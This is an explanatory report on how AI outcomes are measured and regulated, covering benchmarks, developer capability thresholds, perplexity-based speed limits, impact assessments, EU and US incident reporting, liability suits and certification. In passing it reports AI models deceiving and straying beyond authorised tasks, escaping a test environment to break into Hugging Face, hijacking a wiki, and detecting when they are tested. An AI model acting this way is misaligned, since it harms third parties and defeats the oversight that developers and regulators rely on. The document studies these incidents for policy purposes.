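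The sandbox would observe real people, which most benchmarks don't, but it would mainly measure how they work on set tasks. A panel member who loses an hour to a bad answer doesn't face the consequences a worker would, such as an angry passenger. FRAME acknowledges that proxies can mislead unless someone validates them against what they represent. It has not yet published results or exact formulas for its indicators, so nobody knows whether those indicators predict what happens in a workplace.

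### Scores for behaviour that may affect people

Unlike the other two, ImpactBench has been built and has produced scores. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 measures of a model's behaviour. Of these, 460 check for helpful behaviour, such as encouraging a user to reflect, and 349 check that the model avoids harmful behaviour, such as discouraging contact with friends. The simulated users push the model towards failure, so the failure rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

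The models' weakest results were on learning, where they showed the helpful behaviours in 46% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in only 16%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay.

The designers checked part of the scoring by having 19 outside experts review 18 of the 809 measures. When several experts judged the same conversations, pairs of them agreed 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure, and the model grader matched the majority in 83% of cases. The experts were less sure that the conversations tested the right thing, and considered the examples adequate in 20 of 33 assessments. All ten models failed every time on the set of measures that tests whether a model intrudes on users' planning. Archiwaranguprok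 and colleagues say this result needs an audit before anyone blames the models.

None of these checks compares the scores with what happened to people. The Turkish trial, in which pupils given hints did better than those given full answers, offers some indirect support for the learning measures, but only for one subject at one school.

Researchers could check this directly by randomly assigning students to models with high and low learning scores and testing them a few weeks later without AI. Comparing two models would not be enough, because they differ in many other ways. Even using all ten would give researchers only ten data points for judging whether a higher score means more learning. They could get more by instructing one model to behave in different ways, such as giving hints, asking questions or writing the full answer, and measuring what students learn from each.

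## Rules applied before release: capability tests and predicted impacts

Rules against the worst harms apply before release, and they rely on tests of outputs or written predictions of outcomes. A school can try the algebra chatbot for a year and drop it if the pupils learn nothing, but a government can't run a trial like that to find out whether a chatbot will help somebody make a biological weapon.

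### Rules on means, management and results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A *technology-based* rule fixes the means, such as the equipment a factory must install. A *performance-based* rule fixes the result, such as the most of a hazardous chemical that workers may be exposed to, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. A *management-based* rule fixes neither. It makes the company study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. (Coglianese and Lazer call results "social outputs", but they mean things like clean air and safe workers, which are outcomes in the sense used here.)

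Which kind of rule works depends on how cheaply the government can measure results, and on how much companies differ from one another and change over time:

| | Results cheap to measure | Results costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar companies, stable technology | Rules on means or results | Rules on means |
| Varied companies or changing technology | Rules on results | Rules on management |

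If most companies work the same way, a regulator can find one good method and require it. In a fast-changing industry, the required method soon goes out of date, and companies have little reason to look for a better one. A rule on results avoids this problem, but only if the regulator can measure the result or something closely correlated with it.

Food safety shows what happens when neither works well. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to find the points in their process where they could stop contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor it and correct any failures. Companies choose the limits, and inspectors check their plans and records.

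The weakness of such rules is that a company may plan badly or ignore its plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to carry out those plans.

Advanced AI belongs in the bottom right corner of the table because the technology changes within months and nobody can measure how much a new model has changed the chance of a catastrophe. It therefore makes sense that the main safeguards so far are plans that developers write for themselves.

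### Why rules against catastrophe can't wait for results

A rule based on results also works only when someone can stop, repair or compensate for the harm. A factory that exceeds its pollution limit can pay a fine and fit a filter, but a fine cannot reverse an epidemic. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, justifies special measures for extreme risks on the similar ground that their effects could be instantaneous or irreversible.

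Waiting would also teach regulators very little. Suppose people use a system 1,000 times in comparable conditions without a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is p each time, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the bound after n uses without an event is about 3 ÷ n. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 disasters in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million uses without a disaster.

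Even that assumes the uses are independent and alike, which they rarely are. The count has to start again with each new model, and perhaps also when an attacker discovers a new way around the safeguards. For some dangers it is better to count model releases than uses, since a single release could give a terrorist group what it needs. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, the upper bound is still about 14% per release. The true figure may be far lower, but 20 releases are too few to show that.

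### Capability thresholds

Developers instead test whether a model can do something that a disaster would require. A *capability threshold* is a level of tested ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which puts a number on the likelihood or severity of harm, and a compute threshold, which treats the processing power used in training as a stand-in for ability. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, which start from threat scenarios. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, the first in September 2023.

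Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

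"Otherwise" here means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising with every release.

Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which tests would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that a developer whose model has crossed one make "a strong argument" that its safeguards are adequate. Leaving the tests open lets the company use better ones as they appear, but careful people could disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and commits only to its own plans. It reasons that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

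One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates research, depends partly on an observed outcome. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. The doubling is measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. If models would normally gain the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in computing power each year, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase.

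Applying this threshold therefore requires a counterfactual and a judgment about attribution, as assessing any claim about outcomes does. It is also just as difficult, since METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration depended heavily on the method.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, also uses capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It requires safeguards before release if a model has a "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If the capability is "Critical", meaning it could open up new routes to such harm, the framework requires safeguards during development too.

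### Starting from the catastrophe

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety policy, works in the opposite direction. Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". It first lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent, then works out how each might happen, what a model would have to be able to do, and how to test for that. One example runs as follows:

1. *Outcome.* AI finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or significant financial loss.
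2. *Threat scenario.* The AI finds flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, for much less time or money than would be possible without advanced AI.
3. *Enabling capability.* The model can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.
4. *Test.* Evaluators measure whether the model could contribute substantially to the scenario before any safeguards are in place.

Meta rates a model "high" if releasing it could contribute substantially to a scenario, and releases such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk. It rates a model "critical" if even continuing to develop it is dangerous, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned deployment.

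Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes will change less than the abilities of particular models, so a policy built around those outcomes should last longer. Starting from outcomes also gives a reason for every test. For example, a high score on a chemistry exam matters only if a lack of chemical knowledge is what stops an attacker. But the last step is still a test of what the model can do, as it is at Anthropic and OpenAI, so Meta's policy is designed around outcomes but relies mostly on output-based evidence.

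It also depends on people imagining the right scenarios. Meta acknowledges that it can't anticipate them all, and its criteria deliberately exclude some harms. To qualify, a catastrophe must have a plausible pathway, be very large, be impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either strike immediately or be impossible to remedy. Meta's other safety processes handle harms that build up gradually. OpenAI used very similar criteria to choose its categories, which further narrows the difference between the two companies.

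For loss of control over AI, the outcomes Meta names are failures of control, such as losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release, rather than the final harms. This could happen, for example, if a model's behaviour in tests consistently failed to predict its behaviour in use, which is a real possibility now that models often detect that they are being tested. Meta assumes that such a failure would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. That assumption is reasonable for a cautious company, but it means that the "outcome" is another proxy for harm.

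### Release decisions that rested on tests

Test results sometimes stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

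Giving up a planned launch is costly, so the decision is good evidence that a company's own rules can constrain it, but it is no evidence that the tests were right. A model that never reaches the public has no public outcomes to measure, so nobody will find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed anyone or how much good it might have done. A developer's mistake in holding back a safe model will probably go unnoticed, while a mistake in releasing a dangerous one may eventually show.

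Anthropic reached the opposite kind of decision about biology in November 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The tests work best if ability grows gradually, because the developer can then see that a model is nearing the threshold and prepare.

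The higher threshold is also very hard to test directly. A trial would need to compare teams that have the model with teams that have a leading specialist as they try to develop a novel weapon, and no responsible laboratory would run it. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices is relevant only to the lower threshold, and its result was imprecise. For the higher threshold, evaluators have to combine evidence from written tests, safer substitute tasks and expert opinion.

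Anthropic has since gone beyond judging models one at a time. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive still opposes a pause in development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

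### Perplexity as a speed limit

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Such limits require a way to measure ability, and they suggest *perplexity*, which is almost purely an output measure.

Language models first learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. This stage is called *pretraining*. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it hasn't seen:

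loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave three such tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent on average to choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the ability to predict underlies most of what modern AI can do. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he published the company's own figures even though they show competitors where it stands. He proposes shared limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

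Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures in return. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect training done after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article on the dispute. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

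OpenAI's own graph supports the same conclusion. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come from later stages of training.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the playful example that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably make it bad at predicting ordinary text. Even honest developers would struggle to compare figures, because they divide text into tokens differently and train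 on different data.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These are strong objections to a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that, and he had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The two scientists mainly disagree about how much weight perplexity should have. Larsen and colleagues think a temporary limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down.

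Neither company can translate a level of perplexity into an amount of harm. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A limit therefore could not show that a model just below it was safe or that one just above it was dangerous. It could still give developers more time, and the benefit would depend on how they used it.

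### Impact assessments as predictions

Most AI systems will never come near these thresholds, but they can still wrongly refuse somebody a loan or a benefit. Governments increasingly ask organisations to predict the outcomes of such systems in a written *impact assessment* before using them.

The European Union's AI Act calls for a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain organisations first use a high-risk system. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation has to describe:

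- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment if the facts change. This duty is not in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, so there are no mandatory European predictions to check yet.

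Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The score from a long questionnaire places the system on one of four levels, from level I for small, brief and easily reversible effects to level IV for very serious, irreversible ones. Higher levels bring stricter duties. A system at level I or II can decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

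Planned safeguards can lower the risk score. Suppose a system scores 58% of the possible risk points, which puts it at level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the form deducts 15% from the risk score, and the system drops to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction is based on questionnaire answers, before anyone has observed whether the safeguards work.

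ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, offers guidance on when to carry out AI impact assessments, whom to consider and how to document the results. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It sets no requirements, so organisations can't be judged non-compliant with it.

The value of any of these documents depends on whether somebody later compares the predictions with what happened. Canada's rules require departments to monitor the results of their systems and publish information on how well the systems meet their goals, which provides some of the material for that comparison. But a department could do both without going back to its original answers. Similarly, the European duty to update an assessment keeps the description current but doesn't require the organisation to report how many of its predictions came true.

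Many predictions are too vague to check. "The system may disadvantage older applicants," for example, is compatible with almost any result. A benefits office could instead predict that appeals will overturn no more than 5% of refusals in any age group during the first year. Anyone with the appeal records could test that prediction, although they would need a comparison group to tell whether the AI caused the result.

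The organisation that writes the assessment usually also wants to use the system, so it has a reason to predict that harms will be small and safeguards reliable. Outside checks of a random sample of old assessments would weaken that incentive and show which kinds of harm organisations tend to underestimate. If nobody plans such a check, it may come very late, as it did for Wisconsin's dropout warnings, which had been in use for about a decade.

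### NIST's attempt to test for impacts

In 2024 the American standards institute, NIST, launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to replace some of this guesswork with observation. It has three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, testers attack the application to find its flaws. In field testing, people use it as they normally would, which can reveal problems that neither a list of questions nor a determined attacker would find.

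The pilot, ARIA 0.1, used three deliberately harmless tasks. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another had to plan meals for people with particular dietary needs, and a third had to give travel directions and local information. Each task stands for a more serious problem; for example, an application that reveals how a series ends probably can't be trusted with confidential information.

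NIST combines experts' ratings of the conversations with testers' questionnaire answers into an index of how well an application works in its context, including whether its replies suited the person who asked. NIST ran the pilot mainly to try out the testing environment, so the pilot is better evidence that such tests are feasible than that any application is safe.

Like the panels that FRAME proposes, field testers have less at stake than ordinary users. A tester who receives a meal plan containing peanuts can report the mistake on a questionnaire. After release, the same plan might put a customer with a peanut allergy in hospital, and the developer would learn of it only if somebody reported it.

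## Rules applied after release: monitoring, incident reports, liability and certification

Rules that apply after release respond to what an AI system has done to people, so they work only if somebody notices the effect, records it and connects it to the system. The main ones differ in what sets them off and who does the measuring:

| Rule | Trigger | Who measures | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
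| EU incident reports | Serious harm with a likely link to the system | The company that supplies it | Correction or withdrawal |
| US medical device reports | A death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to | The manufacturer | Recall |
| US crash reports | A crash during or just after automated driving | The car company | Investigation, recall |
| Disparate impact law | Unequal results between groups | People who sue, using the employer's records | Lost wages, a change of practice |
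| Liability suits | An injury or a misleading claim | Both sides, before a court | Damages, penalties |
| Outcome certificates (proposed) | The company applies | An independent certifier | A label for buyers |

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

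- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have criticised these terms as vague, according to DLA Piper. "Indirectly" is especially hard to apply. Suppose a hospital's AI system gives a patient low priority, a nurse accepts the ranking, and the patient dies in the waiting room. Whether the system led to the death depends on what the nurse would have done without it.

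If the nurse had overruled the ranking and saved the patient, there would be no serious incident to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include such near misses. The paper lists uses for reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Near misses help with most of these, and since they are usually much more common than deaths, they can reveal a fault sooner.

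The Act also requires companies to look for problems before anyone is hurt. Under *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must "actively and systematically" collect data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. Some of the data can come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the Act's *Recital 155*, providers should learn from experience and correct faults in time. The recital exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces, so the provider of a police system may learn little about how officers use it.

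This duty concerns the system's performance and its compliance with the Act. A provider could track the accuracy of the hospital's rankings for ten years without finding out whether fewer patients died. The European Commission was going to set a compulsory template for monitoring plans, but an amendment replaced it with a voluntary one, due by September 2027. Providers can now design plans that suit their own organisations, but their results will be harder to compare.

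When a serious incident does happen, the provider must report it to the national authority. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for anything else

The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

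The provider needs only a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the harm, not proof. This standard is sensible because a proper investigation could take months. But the provider first judges how likely the link is, and it has an interest in finding no link.

The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes one system and one cause for each incident. If one AI system orders a patient's tests, another assigns beds, and each keeps waiting for the other to act, the delay could harm the patient even though neither system malfunctioned. Each provider could then plausibly blame the other's product.

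### When the European duties begin

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that changed the monitoring template, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, education and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 in regulated products such as medical devices. Some recent papers, including the one by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, still give the August 2026 date.

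Even good reference works give different start dates for incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives two later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

Both readings have some basis in the law. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the chapter sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, whose date did not change. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk have not started to apply. The reading with the later dates is therefore more sensible.

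Many older systems may be exempt from these duties. Under the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules don't cover a model of system already on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same system. It ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for others.

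A company could therefore start selling a recruitment system in November 2027 and never have to report an incident. It would also have a reason to avoid major changes, including some that would make the system safer. The exemption matters less for products built on language models if regulators treat a change of model as a significant change in design.

### Incidents with general-purpose models

Separate duties already apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models. The Digital Omnibus did not delay these duties. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed,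 sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger rules on sharing information about such incidents.

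OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the European duty to report covered this incident but might not cover the next one. The duty begins when a developer places a model on the market. An unreleased internal model was chiefly responsible for the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, also took part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

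In September, OpenAI filed a report about AI agents that had hijacked a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. This is a serious weakness in a rule that defines incidents by their results. An AI system acting outside its developer's control is a warning sign that a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to know about, even if nobody was hurt.

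The Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### American reports on medical devices and driverless cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI systems as devices. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The American rule therefore covers some near misses that the European definition leaves out.

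Incident reports work best when a device fails visibly. If software that reads mammograms begins to miss slightly more cancers because a hospital has bought new scanners, no single case looks like a malfunction. Women whose cancers were missed may not learn for a year or two that they have the disease, and perhaps nobody will connect the diagnosis with the software. Somebody would have to count missed cancers regularly to find the decline.

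In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect gradual decline. The request created no new duties. The FDA can require follow-up studies of particular devices, but its general reporting rule covers individual events.

The road safety agency NHTSA has required crash reports from companies with automated vehicles since 2021. The duty applies if the automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or put someone in hospital. For driverless cars, they report minor crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

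The company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash, a judgement the European rule leaves to the provider. But the reports therefore include many crashes that were somebody else's fault, and researchers have to separate these from the rest afterwards.

Even a clear trigger for reporting incidents works only if companies report honestly. When Cruise reported its 2023 crash in San Francisco, it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA can also investigate a type of vehicle and require a recall.

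The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The AI Act has the same gap, because a provider must report each serious incident but not how many people used the system without one.

### Unequal results and biased outputs

A practice can violate discrimination law because of its results, even when nobody intended to discriminate. In American law, *disparate impact* means that a rule or test applied to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. Under their 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of such an impact.

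Suppose an AI system screens 100 men and 100 women for a job. It rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year, which rules out 5 men and 30 women, and selects 60% of the rest:

men selected = 95 × 0.6 = 57

women selected = 70 × 0.6 = 42

ratio = 42 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.74

The ratio is below 0.8, so the company would have to look more closely. A common test for biased outputs would miss the problem. Testers submit pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and compare the scores. This system ignores names, so both applications in a pair would get the same score.

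Conversely, a system might score women's applications slightly lower in the paired test, but if recruiters ignore the scores, hiring rates won't change. Paired tests are still useful because a company can run them before anyone applies. They also isolate the effect of the name, whereas a gap in selection rates could come from real differences in qualifications.

For that reason, a gap doesn't settle a case. Under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, the employer can defend the practice by showing it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked and the employer refused to adopt it. If the applicant wins, a court can order the employer to change the practice and pay lost wages.

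The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio also depends on which result the evaluator counts. If a benefits office's system flags 4% of one group and 10% of another for fraud checks, the second group is two and a half times as likely to face a check. But if the evaluator counts the people not flagged, the rates are 96% and 90%, a ratio of 0.94.

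The rule also compares groups with each other rather than with what would have happened without the AI. If human recruiters had produced a ratio of 0.6, a system with a ratio of 0.74 would be an improvement but would still fail the rule.

Under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies must give disparate impact cases low priority, so applicants can expect little help from the federal government. They can still sue employers privately, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and the order didn't change that law. Withdrawing the 1978 guidelines would remove the official four-fifths rule, but courts could still consider unequal selection rates.

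To calculate such ratios, a company must know which group each person belongs to. In Europe, privacy law has often made it difficult to use data on characteristics such as ethnicity or health. The Digital Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. For most systems, the law permits this processing but doesn't require it, so a company can choose not to check for bias.

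### The suits against OpenAI

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

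The states have to prove different things for different claims. A state that sues over misleading marketing usually has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, but doesn't have to prove that the product injured a particular person. Output tests could be important evidence in such a case. If ChatGPT regularly gave dangerous advice to testers posing as 14-year-olds, that would undermine a claim that it was safe for children, whether or not a real child followed the advice.

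A family that sues over a death has a harder task, because it must show that the chatbot probably caused it. Courts usually ask whether the person would have died without the defendant's conduct (the "but for" test). If several causes would each have been enough, many American courts ask instead whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the death, so that a defendant cannot escape responsibility just because something else would have caused the same harm.

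Statistics can help, but only up to a point. Suppose a good study found that people who used a chatbot in a certain way had R times the normal risk of suicide. If the chatbot never prevented a suicide, the share of deaths among those users that would not have happened without it is

share caused = 1 − 1 ÷ R

If a chatbot raises the death rate in a group of users to 1.5 times what it would otherwise be, it causes one third of the deaths in that group. Any given death therefore probably had another cause, and every family might lose in court if it relied on the statistics alone. The chatbot's share of the deaths exceeds one half only if it more than doubles the death rate.

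Families also have evidence about the person who died, especially the conversations with the chatbot. If a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help hours before he died, the transcript is much stronger evidence about his case than an average is, but it doesn't establish what he would have done otherwise.

OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The protections could help it show that it took reasonable care, but to show that they work, it would need evidence that fewer young users come to harm.

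### Certificates for demonstrated benefit

Liability rules and incident reports deal with harm, but a harmless product may still be useless. In their July 2026 paper for the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify AI systems partly on evidence of benefit. They identify three gaps that such certificates would close.

Buyers can't tell a trustworthy AI system from one that is merely marketed well, so they won't pay extra for quality, and companies have less reason to provide it. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. In a survey of 56 venture capital investors, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information doesn't necessarily help, because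 a company that is honest about its weaknesses exposes itself to critics and competitors more than one that stays silent.

The second gap is that evaluators test models and their outputs instead of what happens once people use the models. The third is that they measure whether systems avoid harm much more than whether they help. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed ten schemes, including the AI Act, Canada's impact assessment and several standards, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

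The proposed certificates would have tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence many companies already have, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and each higher tier would require stronger evidence of outcomes. The proposal is modeled on LEED, a rating system for green buildings that has four levels and lets a building earn points in several areas without doing perfectly in any of them.

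The tiers are also the paper's answer to the objection that good evidence is expensive. They would keep the entry price low by letting companies use evidence they already have, but that evidence is mostly about outputs and internal processes. A certificate in the lowest tier would therefore be weak evidence of benefit, and a hurried buyer may notice only the label. In the top tier, a single trial can cost nearly $2 million, as the one with biology novices did. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, even if the small ones had better products.

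*Changing models.* A certificate based on a year-long trial may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want evaluation to continue throughout a system's life, but they don't specify how much a system may change before it loses its certificate. Under American medical device law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. A certifier could treat a tutoring chatbot similarly, accepting a new model if it passed agreed output tests and a short trial with pupils, and requiring a full trial every few years. This would work only if the output tests and short trial predicted what pupils learn.

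Somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reasonably want the affected communities to help define it, but parents, teachers and pupils may want different things from the same chatbot. A points system could also hide a harm by giving a high rating to a chatbot that raised the average mark while the weakest pupils fell behind. If companies could choose the outcome after seeing their results, almost any product would look beneficial, so a certifier should at least make them name the outcome, the comparison and the groups of interest before the trial begins.

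Companies that choose and pay their own certifiers can look for lenient ones. The paper acknowledges that the industry could capture certifiers, and calls for independent oversight and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdicts.

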